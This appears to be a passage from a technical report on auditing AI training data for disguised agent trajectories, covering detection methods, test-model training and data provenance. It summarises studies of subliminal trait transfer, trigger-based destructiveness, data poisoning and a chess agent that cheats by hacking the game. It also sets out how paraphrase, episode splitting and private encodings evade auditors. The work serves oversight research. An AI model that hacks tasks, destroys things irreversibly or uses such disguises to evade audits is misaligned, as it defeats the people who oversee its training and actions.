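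The random network is the best test of a new skill, because no model could have encountered it before. The student trained on probabilities beat a simple linear formula, which scored 0.27, so it had learned some of the network's behavior. The student trained only on text learned to answer with four numbers, as the task required, but the numbers were useless. Letter counting did transfer through text alone, but the untrained model already got 27.3% right. The text-only student in the French experiment learned from a different teacher and needed 50 times as many examples.

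The chess result looks closest to agentic skill. The model has up to 100 steps to beat a chess engine, which it can do only by hacking the game. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences won 43.2% of their games. However, the model tried to cheat in 10.9% of games before this training, so it could evidently already act as an agent. The training made it much more willing to cheat, which is a change of inclination. The students also trained on probabilities, which an ordinary text corpus does not contain.

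Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, used agent data for both training and testing. They trained a teacher model to prefer deleting things, had it write short plans for harmless tasks, and removed every plan that mentioned deletion or anything similar. Student models trained on the remaining plans irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes in an environment that carried out their commands, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model and 11.2% for students of a teacher that had learned reversible actions in the same format. An AI auditor removed only one of 1,200 filtered plans, and students trained on the rest were no less destructive.

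The student again acquired an inclination and did not become more capable in general. When Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to be destructive only after a trigger phrase, its students did not inherit the condition, though the teacher had learned it rather weakly. An agent's policy consists largely of such conditions, which determine what it does after each observation. No student in these experiments acquired a multi-step skill that it lacked.

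### Finding a subliminal signal

The number lists look meaningless to a reader, but they are not statistically identical to ordinary ones. In Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, the researchers search for the instruction that makes the teacher's data most probable under the original model. The expected loss under a candidate instruction $s$ is a constant plus the relative entropy between the model's answers under the true instruction $s^*$ and under $s$:

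$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\left[D\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)\right]$$

The true instruction gives the lowest possible value, so with enough data the method can identify it from the numbers. In practice, the method recovered an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. It needs access to the starting model, and it worked less reliably when the researchers had installed the trait with a steering vector. It might also fail on skills, since Dubiński and colleagues found no instruction that reproduced their students' letter counting or network predictions.

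Other methods look inside the model. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the parameter updates computed from such data during training correlate with the teacher's steering vector. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies traits from the student's LoRA adapter without using the data. The volume of data may also help an auditor, because demonstrations of subliminal learning usually take tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

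Testing the text cannot reveal a signal that exists only in the loss mask, which determines which tokens a model learns from. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained a small Llama model on numbers from an ordinary random number generator, with no teacher model. They used the mask to skip 27% of the numbers, chosen for their predicted effect on the model. The model named elephants as its favourite animal 17% of the time before training and 80% after, while skipping numbers at random had almost no effect. An auditor who received the full text without the mask would have had nothing to find. The work is preliminary, and the numbers that worked best differed between models and even between training runs.

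The effect of bad training data can also depend on the rest of the corpus. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, each with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. The model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, much as it had before fine-tuning. When the researchers mixed the same kind of data with clean examples that lacked the instruction, so that only a fifth of the mixture was bad, the rate under that instruction rose to 16%. Their explanation is that the clean examples taught the model to associate the bad behaviour with the instruction instead of with the task. The models were small and the datasets purpose-built, but an auditor who tested the suspicious documents alone could have concluded that they were harmless.

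## What an auditor can detect by examining the text

The cheapest check an auditor can make is to examine the declared text without training anything on it. There are four main methods:

| Method | What it takes in | What it flags | What weakens it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram matching | Runs of consecutive words | A run that also occurs in a known text | Almost any rewording |
| Embedding similarity | Numerical representations of meaning | A document close in meaning to a known text | Summaries and short fragments |
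| Language-model judge | The document, usually beside a known text | The same content in other words | Having no known text to compare |
| Statistical screening | The probability a reference model gives each token | Text that is unusually hard or easy to predict | Fluent prose |

Most of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from searches for benchmark contamination (leaked test questions). *TRACER* (2026) reports that in these searches, matching words is easiest to scale up, embeddings find more, and judges handle paraphrase better. But those searches start from the test questions, while an auditor doesn't have the original trajectories and should therefore expect lower detection rates than those published.

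### Matching words

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. *Tmax* (2026), which trains agents to use a computer terminal, flags a training task if any 13 consecutive tokens also appear in a benchmark task. *K2-Horizon* (2026) scans all of its models' training data for 8-grams, giving rare ones more weight, and warns that this will miss paraphrased or translated items.

An auditor could match the declared data against public trajectories and agent benchmarks. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA ran a similar check on its own data and found Terminal-Bench tasks almost word for word in agent training prompts, with different file paths. But if a developer collected its trajectories privately, an auditor has nothing to match them against.

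Rewording defeats string matching even when the auditor has the original text. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 13B on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and its score rose from 54.8 to 85.9. When they did the same with GSM-8K, the set of school maths problems, the score rose from 28.7 to 95.3. In a detection test on three MMLU subjects, 10-gram matching caught none of the paraphrases. This was partly by design, because the researchers had a model rephrase each question until string matching no longer caught it. Adaptive rewriting of this kind lowers detection rates further.

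More recent filters do little better. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates", which are training items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words, or a harder problem that includes it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP and for 76% of problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks. When they applied several developers' published filters to the confirmed duplicates, the best single method removed 6.5% of those for CodeForces and 0.3% of those for MBPP. Olmo's developers had already filtered this data, so some of the easier matches were probably gone.

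### Comparing meanings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and cosine similarity measures how closely two lists agree. Rewording a text changes its embedding much less than its n-grams, but the auditor has to choose a similarity threshold for flagging texts. Yang and colleagues found that no single threshold worked across subjects. A threshold of 0.8 separated paraphrases from unrelated questions in abstract algebra but missed many paraphrases in sociology, and a threshold of 0.4 would have flagged many unrelated algebra questions.

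High similarity doesn't prove that a match is a duplicate either. Among the closest 0.1% of matches that Spiesberger and colleagues examined, between 60% and 85% of those with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, and almost none of those below 0.35 were.

An auditor without the originals could compare whole corpora instead. *MidTool* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 20.3-billion-token corpus for teaching models to use tools, which combines web pages, manuals and code with exercises and trajectories that language models wrote. In a two-dimensional plot of embeddings from 2,000 examples per dataset, this corpus overlapped only slightly with general web text and filled regions of its own. If the corpus for a supposed translation program landed in those regions, an auditor would have good reason to ask why. Such an overlap would mean much less for a programming corpus, because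 the researchers attribute the difference partly to documentation and workflow descriptions, which any programming corpus contains.

Computing power shouldn't be much of an obstacle. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded about 260 gigabytes of text in two days on eight H100 GPUs.

### Asking a language model

A language-model judge reads two texts and decides whether they have the same content. In the 2023 tests, a judge based on GPT-4 detected paraphrased questions far better than n-gram matching did and was more consistent than embeddings. It also found rewordings of 21 of the 164 HumanEval programming problems in a public dataset generated by another model.

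The most detailed recent test is in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*. NVIDIA altered questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1 in 13 ways and mixed them with 731 questions from a similar benchmark. Word matching found 26.3% of the altered questions, embeddings found 61.2%, and the judge found 87.5%. None of them flagged an unrelated question. Some of the alterations resemble disguises for trajectories, and the three methods together caught them at different rates:

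| Alteration | Share caught | Closest disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | Retelling every step |
| Keeping only the middle | 82.6% | Splitting the episode |
| Making the problem more abstract | 73.6% | Summarising the episode |

Many of the missed texts had been altered so much that the original question was no longer identifiable. A model would probably learn little from a summary that has lost this much.

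These rates depend on the judge being given the right question to compare. NVIDIA's pipeline uses word matching and embeddings to shortlist pairs, and the judge compares only those. The pipeline also compares only problem statements, which is how developers usually check agent data. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares the instructions for 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items and leaves out the expected results. An auditor would care more about the steps the agent took.

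Without the original trajectory, the judge has to decide whether a document retells an agent's work at all, which is harder. It could look for a dozen nearly identical attempts in a row, or for details that a human author probably wouldn't record. A one-paragraph retelling of the date-parsing episode might contain neither. None of the contamination studies measures how often a judge would be right about such a document.

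### Looking for unusual text

An auditor can screen documents statistically without having the original trajectories. The auditor runs a reference model over each document and measures how well it predicts the text, often in bits per byte (the training loss in bits, averaged over bytes instead of tokens). *IQuest-Q1* (2026) uses this measure on agent trajectories to see how well a model in training has learned to predict competent agents. An auditor would instead keep the model fixed and compare documents.

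Text in a private code should stand out because a language model can barely predict it. A fluent retelling is more likely to be unusually predictable, since a language model probably wrote it. But legitimate corpora also contain a lot of synthetic text, so high predictability alone doesn't show that a text is a disguised trajectory. NVIDIA generated about 2.83 trillion tokens of synthetic text in Indian languages. Well-made steganography may leave nothing unusual in the text.

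A more specific test would use two reference models that are identical except that one was also trained on agent trajectories. The auditor would look for documents that the one trained on trajectories predicts much better than the other does. This should pick out agents' commands even after a developer has deleted the terminal output. It is harder to guess whether the test would pick out trajectories rewritten as prose, because training on logs may not make a model much better at predicting stories about them.

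### Linking the pieces of a split episode

Splitting an episode leaves its wording intact, so word matching becomes useful again. The auditor can match samples against each other without having the original episode. In the date-parsing episode, one fragment ends with an edited parser and another begins with the same file. They share file and function names, and the state of the file shows which came first. However, programmers' commits can be linked in the same way, so the auditor would still need signs of an agent, such as searches that led nowhere.

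Even if the developer has changed the names, embeddings might still link fragments from the same task. *Divergent Paths* (2026) embedded each action and observation from repeated attempts at the same tasks and found clusters of recurring states. Simple classifiers trained on a few attempts at a task could predict whether other attempts had succeeded, with scores of up to 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The text evidently carries a lot of information about the state of an episode. An auditor might use this to find fragments from dozens of attempts at one task, which would be odd in human writing. But the paper used complete, undisguised episodes, and fragments would be harder to match to a task.

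A developer with good records can trace each training example to the trajectory it came from. *TrajLong* (2026) turned trajectories into question-and-answer examples and screened them for test questions. If one example was flagged, it discarded the whole trajectory and everything made from it. An outside auditor has to reconstruct those links.

A random sample makes this much harder. If the auditor receives each document with probability $s$, both halves of a given pair arrive with probability $s^2$, which is one in 10,000 for a 1% sample. If an episode is split into six pieces, the chance of receiving at least two is about 0.15%. If the corpus contains 100,000 such episodes, the sample will include about 6,000 pieces, but only about 5% of them will have a partner in the sample. The auditor would do better to search the entire corpus for partners to each document in a small sample, which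 requires the developer to let the auditor query all the data.

### When most flags are wrong

Disguised trajectories may be rare, and then even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1% of a million samples are disguised, and that the detector catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 2% of honest samples:

| | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 10,000 | 6,000 |
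| Honest | 990,000 | 19,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 25,800 |

Published accuracy figures can hide how often a detector's flags would be wrong on real data, because test sets usually contain far more positives than real data does. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a small model to recognise duplicates of CodeForces problems, and 107 of its 110 flags were correct. But a quarter of the test pairs were duplicates. The model caught 84% of them and wrongly flagged three of the 384 other pairs. At those rates, if only 1% of pairs were duplicates, about 52% of its flags would be right. Three errors are also too few to estimate the false-flag rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.3%, and at 2.3% the share of correct flags would fall from 52% to about 27%.

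A second detector with the same error rates would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first one's. Among the 25,800 flagged samples, it would flag 3,600 disguised and 396 honest ones, so 90% of the samples that both detectors flagged would be disguised. In practice, both detectors would probably flag the same honest tutorials.

An auditor might give up on judging individual documents and look at the flag rate for the whole corpus. In the example it is 2.58%, when an honest corpus would give 2%. Chance can't explain the gap, because in a million samples the flag rate would normally vary by only about 0.014 percentage points. If the detector catches a share $t$ of disguised samples and wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest ones, a flag rate of $r$ implies that the disguised share is:

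$$\pi = \frac{r - f}{t - f}$$

With $f$ at 2%, this gives the correct answer of 1%. If $f$ is 2.3%, the disguised share is about 0.5%, and if $f$ is 2.58%, the corpus contains no disguised trajectories. The overall rate is decisive only if the auditor knows the false-flag rate on this developer's honest data to within a few tenths of a percentage point.

The auditor can measure the false-flag rate very precisely on a control corpus, but the rate may be different for the declared data. Honest documents that describe work step by step are the most likely to be falsely flagged. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* reports that around 14% of about 250,000 passages sampled from a web corpus contained explicit multi-step workflows. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 10% of such passages and 0.7% of everything else. If such passages make up 14% of the control corpus, the false-flag rate is 2.0%. If they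 make up 20% of the developer's honest data, the rate there is 2.56%, and nearly all of the excess has an innocent explanation.

A programming corpus could easily differ from the control by that much, since it probably contains many tutorials, incident reports and pull requests. The auditor can reduce this problem by comparing documents of the same type, such as tutorials with tutorials. Text from before about 2020 is a safe control because there were hardly any language-model agents to write about then. But it is dated, since models now help write many honest tutorials.

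### Does text that teaches acting have to look like acting?

If a text can teach a model to act only when it looks like a record of action, disguising it makes it less useful for training, and auditors can be more optimistic. Some evidence supports this premise. *ZGCM-1* (2026) found that agents performed substantially worse when the format of their fine-tuning data, including where observations appeared, didn't match the environment they would work in. And daVinci-Dev's mid-trained models could work as agents without fine-tuning only if they had seen executed trajectories. But activation can supply the format later, so neither finding shows that the earlier data has to look like a trajectory.

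The contamination research offers evidence against the claim. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of the murder mysteries in a reasoning test called MuSR, with worked solutions, and tested it on the other half. Training on exact copies raised its accuracy from 66.0% to 87.3%, and training on mysteries with the same underlying logic but a new story raised it to 86.2%. Training on the non-duplicate items in Olmo's data whose embeddings were closest to the test questions made almost no difference. The model was learning almost entirely from the structure of the problems rather than their wording.

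Rewriting did lower accuracy in another experiment. On a set of logic puzzles, training on exact copies raised accuracy on the unseen half from 36.9% to 43.4%. When the researchers shuffled the clues, substituted new categories and paraphrased the result, accuracy fell to 28.4%. They suggest that the accumulated changes to the puzzles and their solutions may have caused the drop. Most of the gains in these experiments also didn't carry over to related tests, and an agent's skill is of little use if it doesn't transfer to new tasks. Basic programming problems were an exception. Training on rewritten versions raised the model's score on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%, while exact copies didn't help.

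Jiang and colleagues argue that much of the information a model needs to use tools is in manuals, documentation and code that contain no records of agents at work. Training on their corpus made models better at using tools, even when the comparison models received the same fine-tuning. But close to half of the corpus consists of synthetic exercises and trajectories, so this result doesn't cleanly test the argument.

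The claim seems wrong about wording and partly right about structure. The date-parsing text has to show the error before the edit, but it can do so in a log or in a story. A judge can look for that structure, but honest accounts of debugging have it too. So a developer may not have to sacrifice much training value to make one document look ordinary.

The quantity of disguised data is harder to hide, though this depends on the size of the dataset it is mixed into. AgentFounder gained 3.8 points from its first 15 billion tokens of mid-training. If a disguise needed as much data, in documents of ordinary length, it would raise the flag rate of the detector in the example from 2% to about 2.09% in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. No auditor could distinguish that increase from the effect of a slightly unusual mix of tutorials. In a mid-training set of 100 billion tokens, the flag rate would be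 10.7%. An auditor should therefore insist on receiving the data for each training stage separately.

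## Training a test model to find out what the data teaches

An auditor can train a test model on the declared data and see whether the model becomes a better agent. This measures the skill that a disguise has to preserve, so the auditor doesn't need to identify the disguised documents or know how they were disguised.

Nobody appears to have trained a test model on deliberately disguised trajectories to see what they teach. But developers run nearly the same experiment to find out whether a corpus is worth training on.

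### How developers measure the effect of a corpus

Jiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Hephaestus*, assembled 103 billion tokens of tool documentation, trajectories, code and general text, and trained Llama-3-8B further on them. They then gave this model and the original Llama-3-8B the same instruction fine-tuning, so any difference in scores should come from the corpus. These are some of the results on BFCL and on AgentBench, which tests agents in six environments:

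| Test | Without the corpus | With the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, version 2 | 62.12 | 70.78 |
| BFCL, version 3, multi-turn tasks | 2.6 | 9.6 |
| AgentBench, databases | 29.7 | 41.7 |
| AgentBench, household tasks | 32.0 | 46.0 |
| AgentBench, knowledge graphs | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| AgentBench, web shopping | 66.1 | 63.9 |

Scores also fell slightly in the two AgentBench environments not shown. An auditor who tested only web shopping would have concluded that the corpus taught nothing useful to an agent.

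Other studies give the same reason to use several tests. In *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025), adding 280 general programming trajectories to 213 that fix reported issues left the score on SWE-bench Verified at 11.0%, although a broader mixture raised it. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) reports that AgentFounder's mid-training helped more with finding information than with tasks that depend on knowledge.

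### The procedure

An audit based on this kind of experiment would have four steps:

1. Choose a starting model with little agentic skill, since a model that is already a good agent has less to learn.
2. Train one copy on a sample of the declared data and another on the same number of tokens from a control corpus.
3. Give both copies the same activation, in several different amounts.
4. Compare their scores on multi-step tasks, and how much activation each needs to reach a given score.

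The auditor should repeat the training several times, because two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models.

*No Second Run* (2026), a report on pre-training a 30-billion-parameter model, gives a simple way to compare the amounts of activation. For most models its researchers tested, the score rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the amount of fine-tuning data, $N$:

$$s(N) = b + k \log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0}$$

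Here $b$ is the score after the smallest amount, $N_0$, and $k$ is the gain from each tenfold increase. The amount needed to reach a target score $s^*$ is then:

$$N^* = N_0 \cdot 10^{(s^* - b)/k}$$

Kimi-Dev's 48-fold saving in agent data is a comparison of this kind.

### An invented example

Suppose an auditor is examining a 100-billion-token mid-training set for a programming assistant. The auditor takes an open model with 8 billion parameters, trains three copies on 20 billion tokens of the declared data, and trains three more on 20 billion tokens of ordinary web text. All the scores below are invented. They are the average percentages of 500 agent tasks that each group of three models solves:

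| Trajectories used for activation | Control corpus | Declared data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 28 | 32 |

The models trained on the declared data reach 25% after 1,000 trajectories. For the control models, $b$ is 12 and $k$ is 8, so they need $100 \times 10^{13/8}$, or about 4,200. The declared data therefore cuts the number of activation trajectories needed by a factor of about four.

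To see whether chance could explain the gap, look at the individual runs after 1,000 trajectories. The control models score 19.0, 20.4 and 20.6, and the others score 23.8, 25.2 and 26.0. The variances are 0.76 and 1.24, and with so few runs a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either way:

$$5.0 \pm 2.78\sqrt{\frac{0.76}{3} + \frac{1.24}{3}} = 5.0 \pm 2.3$$

The true difference is probably between 2.7 and 7.3 points, so the declared data almost certainly teaches more agentic skill than web text does. The variation between runs is realistic, since *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports differences of about 1 point on SWE-bench Verified.

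Training the test models takes a moderate amount of compute. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, each run takes about $10^{21}$ operations, or about 670 hours on one H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed. Six runs would take about 4,000 chip-hours, while *No Second Run* puts a full frontier pre-training run at hundreds of thousands.

### Why activation is necessary

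A base model, which has had no fine-tuning, usually can't operate agent software. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) report in *Before They Can Solve* that base models score near zero on complete coding tasks because they can't reliably produce a well-formed tool call. Without activation, both test models might score zero regardless of what they had learned.

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, got around this by starting each episode with three steps from another agent's trajectory and letting the base model continue. Six base models then solved between 7% and 38% of SWE-bench Verified. But the results depended heavily on format. On a sample of 100 problems, one Qwen model solved 33.0% when the episode used a mixture of Markdown and XML, and 4.3% when it used JSON.

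Their tests of their own model during training show that an auditor could easily confuse knowing the interface with knowing how to act. A training stage with question-and-answer and instruction data but no trajectories raised the share of valid tool calls from 79.8% to 97.1%, yet the model still solved only 10.2% of the problems. The next stage introduced trajectory-like data, and the score rose to 27.3% as the model edited and tested code more often. That stage also used longer documents, so the trajectories may not account for all of the gain. Over the last third of the stage, the agent score rose by 4.35 points while the average on conventional benchmarks rose by 0.09, so those benchmarks would have missed much of the improvement.

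If the declared data contains tool-call syntax and the control corpus doesn't, activation removes much of the resulting unfair advantage by teaching both models the same format. But activation can also bias the comparison. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that comparisons between models can depend heavily on the choice of fine-tuning data, so the auditor should use more than one set. Each set should also be small, because large ones nearly erased the benefit of mid-training in the Kimi-Dev and daVinci-Dev experiments.

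Activating agentic ability learned in pre-training may not require trajectories. *No Second Run* took a model that had seen openly agentic data in pre-training and fine-tuned it on 6.33 billion tokens of maths, science, code and instruction-following, without reinforcement learning. The model then averaged 58.4% on four agentic benchmarks. This kind of fine-tuning is useful to an auditor because it directly teaches the model little about acting as an agent.

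The auditor should also vary the action names and call formats in the final test. Some trained agents did much worse when researchers renamed their actions, so a model's advantage might be limited to one interface. If the advantage persists with names that appear in neither the training data nor the activation set, it is better evidence of agentic skill.

### Whether a small test model is good enough

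The test model will usually be much smaller than the developer's. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of several sizes on ten datasets. Across those datasets, the losses of a 57-million-parameter model closely tracked those of a 760-million-parameter model that used 175 times as much computing power. This was true even on tasks where the small model did no better than guessing. At a 370-fold gap in computing power, the match was weaker on two of six test sets. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) also finds that the effect of data on loss depends only mildly on scale, for models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

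Training settings can matter more than the size of the test model. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that a slightly higher learning rate, which makes each training update larger, could reverse the ranking of two versions of the same corpus. With a very low learning rate, a small model ranked 23 corpora almost exactly as a billion-parameter model did with its settings tuned for each corpus. An auditor should therefore check that a result holds at more than one learning rate, including a very low one.

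These studies measure how well models predict text, and a model with 57 million parameters won't complete many agent tasks. Yu and colleagues offer a possible link between text prediction and agent performance. They replayed successful trajectories and ran the tests after every code change to find the step at which the tests first passed. In the date-parsing episode, this would be the edit at step 4. They then measured how much probability each base model assigned to that action, ignoring the formatting of the tool call. The resulting ranking of ten base models had a correlation of 0.964 with the ranking of their finished versions on SWE-bench Verified. For scores on HumanEval's short programming problems, the correlation was −0.394.

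An auditor could use this measure when a test model is too weak to finish whole tasks, though nobody has shown that it works for very small models or for comparing corpora. *APTBench* (2025), a ready-made alternative, turns agent tasks into questions for base models, but Yu and colleagues judged 43% of the 1,682 software questions they checked to be invalid, because the marked answer was wrong or another answer was also right.

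### How the test fares against each disguise

Prose retellings, missing observations and scattered fragments cause the test no special difficulty, because it doesn't need the original trajectories or the missing pieces of an episode. Even in a small sample, where few fragments can be matched to others from the same episode, each one can teach the model something. If the disguise has removed what the data could teach, neither the test model nor the developer's model will improve.

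A test model might also fail to improve for other reasons, most likely dilution. Suppose a developer hides 15 billion tokens of disguised trajectories, the amount that gave AgentFounder its first gains. In a 10-trillion-token corpus, a random sample of 20 billion tokens would contain only 30 million of them, and their effect would probably be too small to measure. In a 100-billion-token mid-training set, the same size sample would contain 3 billion, giving the auditor a much better chance of detecting an effect.

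Screening the text first can raise the share of disguised samples in the test data. In the earlier detector example, they made up 1% of all samples but 23% of the flagged ones. The auditor can train one test model on the flagged samples and another on samples that the same detector flagged in the control corpus. The auditor would be wise to test an ordinary mixture as well, since some data has a different effect when a model trains on it alone.

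A private encoding can defeat the test if the developer teaches the key elsewhere, because activation with ordinary commands won't teach the test model what the code words mean. Training the test model on the declared data from every stage, in order, would help if that data includes the key, but not if the developer supplies the key after the audit.

Subliminal signals mostly require the student to start from the same model as the teacher, so the auditor should ask for the developer's own starting model. The auditor should also ask for the loss mask. At least one activation should use reinforcement learning, because models that score equally before it can differ widely afterwards.

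### Tracing the improvement to particular documents

If the test model improves, the auditor will want to know which documents are responsible. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes the influence of a training example as the extent to which giving it more or less weight changes some behaviour of the model. If $\phi$ measures the behaviour, and $\theta_\epsilon$ is the model that results from giving example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, then:

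$$I(z, \phi) = \left.\frac{d\,\phi(\theta_\epsilon)}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon = 0}$$

An auditor could let $\phi$ be the loss on the edit that makes a failing test pass. Documents with a strongly negative influence would be the ones that taught the model to make such edits.

Measuring each document's effect directly would mean retraining the model for every document, so researchers use approximations. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) adjusts a model in two opposite directions and looks for documents whose loss differs between the two versions. Its estimates agreed well with the results of retraining from scratch. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) says recent studies have found that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the effects of actually removing or reweighting examples. Khaddaj and colleagues used influence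 estimates to predict the losses of image classifiers trained on different subsets of ImageNet, and the correlation with the real losses was only about 0.21. Computing the estimates with a much smaller model barely lowered the correlation.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make. A developer or an overzealous auditor could do this to blame an innocent source. The two could avoid a dispute by agreeing on the methods in advance.

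Retraining without a whole source is more dependable, but it can take many runs. The corpus in *No Second Run* had 1,053 subsets, so leaving out each one would take more than a thousand runs, before any repeats. An auditor could use influence estimates to shortlist sources and retrain only to check those.

### The objection from honest data

If a developer's data improves the test model, the developer can credibly reply that programming data makes models better agents and that the corpus contains a lot of it. The reconstructed pull requests in *daVinci-Dev* raised agent scores even though they contained no records of an agent at work. Adding real trajectories to them raised the larger model's score after fine-tuning from 56.5% to only 57.8%. An auditor who measured the effect of each corpus could hardly have told which one contained trajectories.

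Ordinary web pages can have a large effect too. To build the Hephaestus corpus, the researchers searched a web crawl for pages similar to their tool documentation and trajectories, and kept about 80 billion tokens after filtering. The model trained on the full corpus scored 70.78 on the second version of BFCL. A version trained without the web pages scored 49.86, lower than the 62.12 scored by the model that had never seen the corpus.

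Choosing documents for their resemblance to a test is an accepted way to build a training set. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks ordinary documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. Models trained on the selected documents performed as well as models trained with 1.8 to 2.8 times as much computing power on other leading datasets. A developer who openly chose web pages that resemble programming tasks could therefore fail the audit even if the corpus contained no agent trajectories.

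The obvious remedy is a more suitable control. In the invented example, suppose the auditor trains three more models on honest code, pull requests and tutorials, and they average 24% after 1,000 trajectories. If the scores vary as before, the declared data's advantage shrinks to 1.0 ± 2.3 points, which could easily be zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 1-point difference, when the standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs is also 1 point, the number of runs needed on each corpus is about:

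$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \sigma^2}{1^2} \approx 16$$

The auditor could do 32 runs, but they wouldn't establish whether the developer's data contains disguised trajectories. A real difference of 1 point might only mean that the developer's ordinary text is better than the ordinary text in the control corpus.

An auditor might learn more from which skills improve than from the total improvement. In *TRACE*, Kang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) define a capability as one or more actions that a model must take to solve some group of tasks, such as locating the right file. They build a small environment to train each capability that an agent lacks. An auditor could use environments like these to test separately whether a model finds the right file, writes a good fix and revises it after a failed test.

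Kimi-Dev's preparatory training, which drew much of its data from finished code changes, mostly improved the model's first attempt at a fix. If the declared data instead mainly improves how a test model responds to failed tests, disguised trajectories become a more plausible explanation. But honest accounts of debugging could have the same effect, and nobody has measured whether disguised data produces this pattern. The objection therefore still holds for concealment.

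### Rules about effects and rules about formats

A regulator could restrict any data that raises a standard test model's agent score by more than a set amount, rather than banning documents formatted as agent trajectories. Disguising trajectories would then be largely pointless, because the rule would apply whatever the documents look like. The auditor wouldn't have to prove intent, and the objection about honest data would no longer be a defence.

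Lawful tool developers would bear much of the burden. A program that only suggests the next line of code needs to learn from code and pull requests, which also make better agents. Training on the Hephaestus corpus raised accuracy on one group of single-turn function calls from 72.5% to 84.3%, and it also raised the multi-turn score. A developer who only wanted a model to call a calculator correctly might have to give up useful data, apply for an exemption or sell a worse product.

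An effect rule is also harder to follow. A developer can check for trajectories in a recognisable format before training anything, but it has to train test models to learn whether a corpus exceeds a limit on effects. Even then, the result depends partly on chance. If the limit is 5 points and an honest developer's corpus has a true effect of 4, the corpus has about an 11% probability of failing, given three runs on each side and the variation in the invented example. The regulator would also have to specify the starting model, activation set and tasks, and update them as models improve. The limit would have to apply to all the data together, or a developer could divide it into batches that each pass.

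An effect rule makes more sense as a trigger for closer inspection than as a ban. If a corpus exceeded the limit, the developer would have to explain where the data came from. A developer of legitimate programming tools could do so and continue.

### Testing the developer's finished model

Testing the finished model is a more direct way to find out whether a developer has built an agent. The auditor doesn't have to do any mid-training, and the result reflects the real starting model, the loss mask, the full scale of training and any data the developer didn't declare.

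The finished model still needs activation by fine-tuning before it is tested, and there is some evidence that this works. Yu and colleagues gave three base models identical fine-tuning, and the models scored 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% on SWE-bench Verified, the same order as their publicly released versions. Testing without activation is riskier, because scores before fine-tuning can rank checkpoints differently from scores after it. Between two checkpoints in *No Second Run*, the average score before fine-tuning fell from 61.41 to 60.76, while the average after fine-tuning rose from 66.22 to 66.83. These are small differences from single runs, but over the later checkpoints the rankings before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of only 0.438.

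An auditor can train a test model before the main run begins, but can test the finished model only after the developer has spent the money and acquired the capability. Testing the finished model also doesn't show what the disputed data contributed, because there is no otherwise identical model trained without that data.

The two tests are most informative together. If the finished model is a strong agent after a small activation, but the declared data barely improves a test model's performance as an agent, the gap might be due to scale, too small a sample, or training data the developer didn't declare.

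## Checking where data came from and what the model was trained on

An auditor who examines the declared text, or trains a test model on it, assumes that the developer trained on the same data. Even if the developer did, the declaration might describe the data falsely, for example by calling retold agent episodes ordinary tutorials. Researchers have made progress on proving which data went into a model, but auditors still depend mostly on records and people to find out where the data came from.

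### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a method with four steps:

1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every document, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the text. It combines the hashes into a seed, which determines the model's starting parameters and the order in which it reads the data.
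2. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters.
3. Afterwards, it gives the auditor a training transcript containing the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
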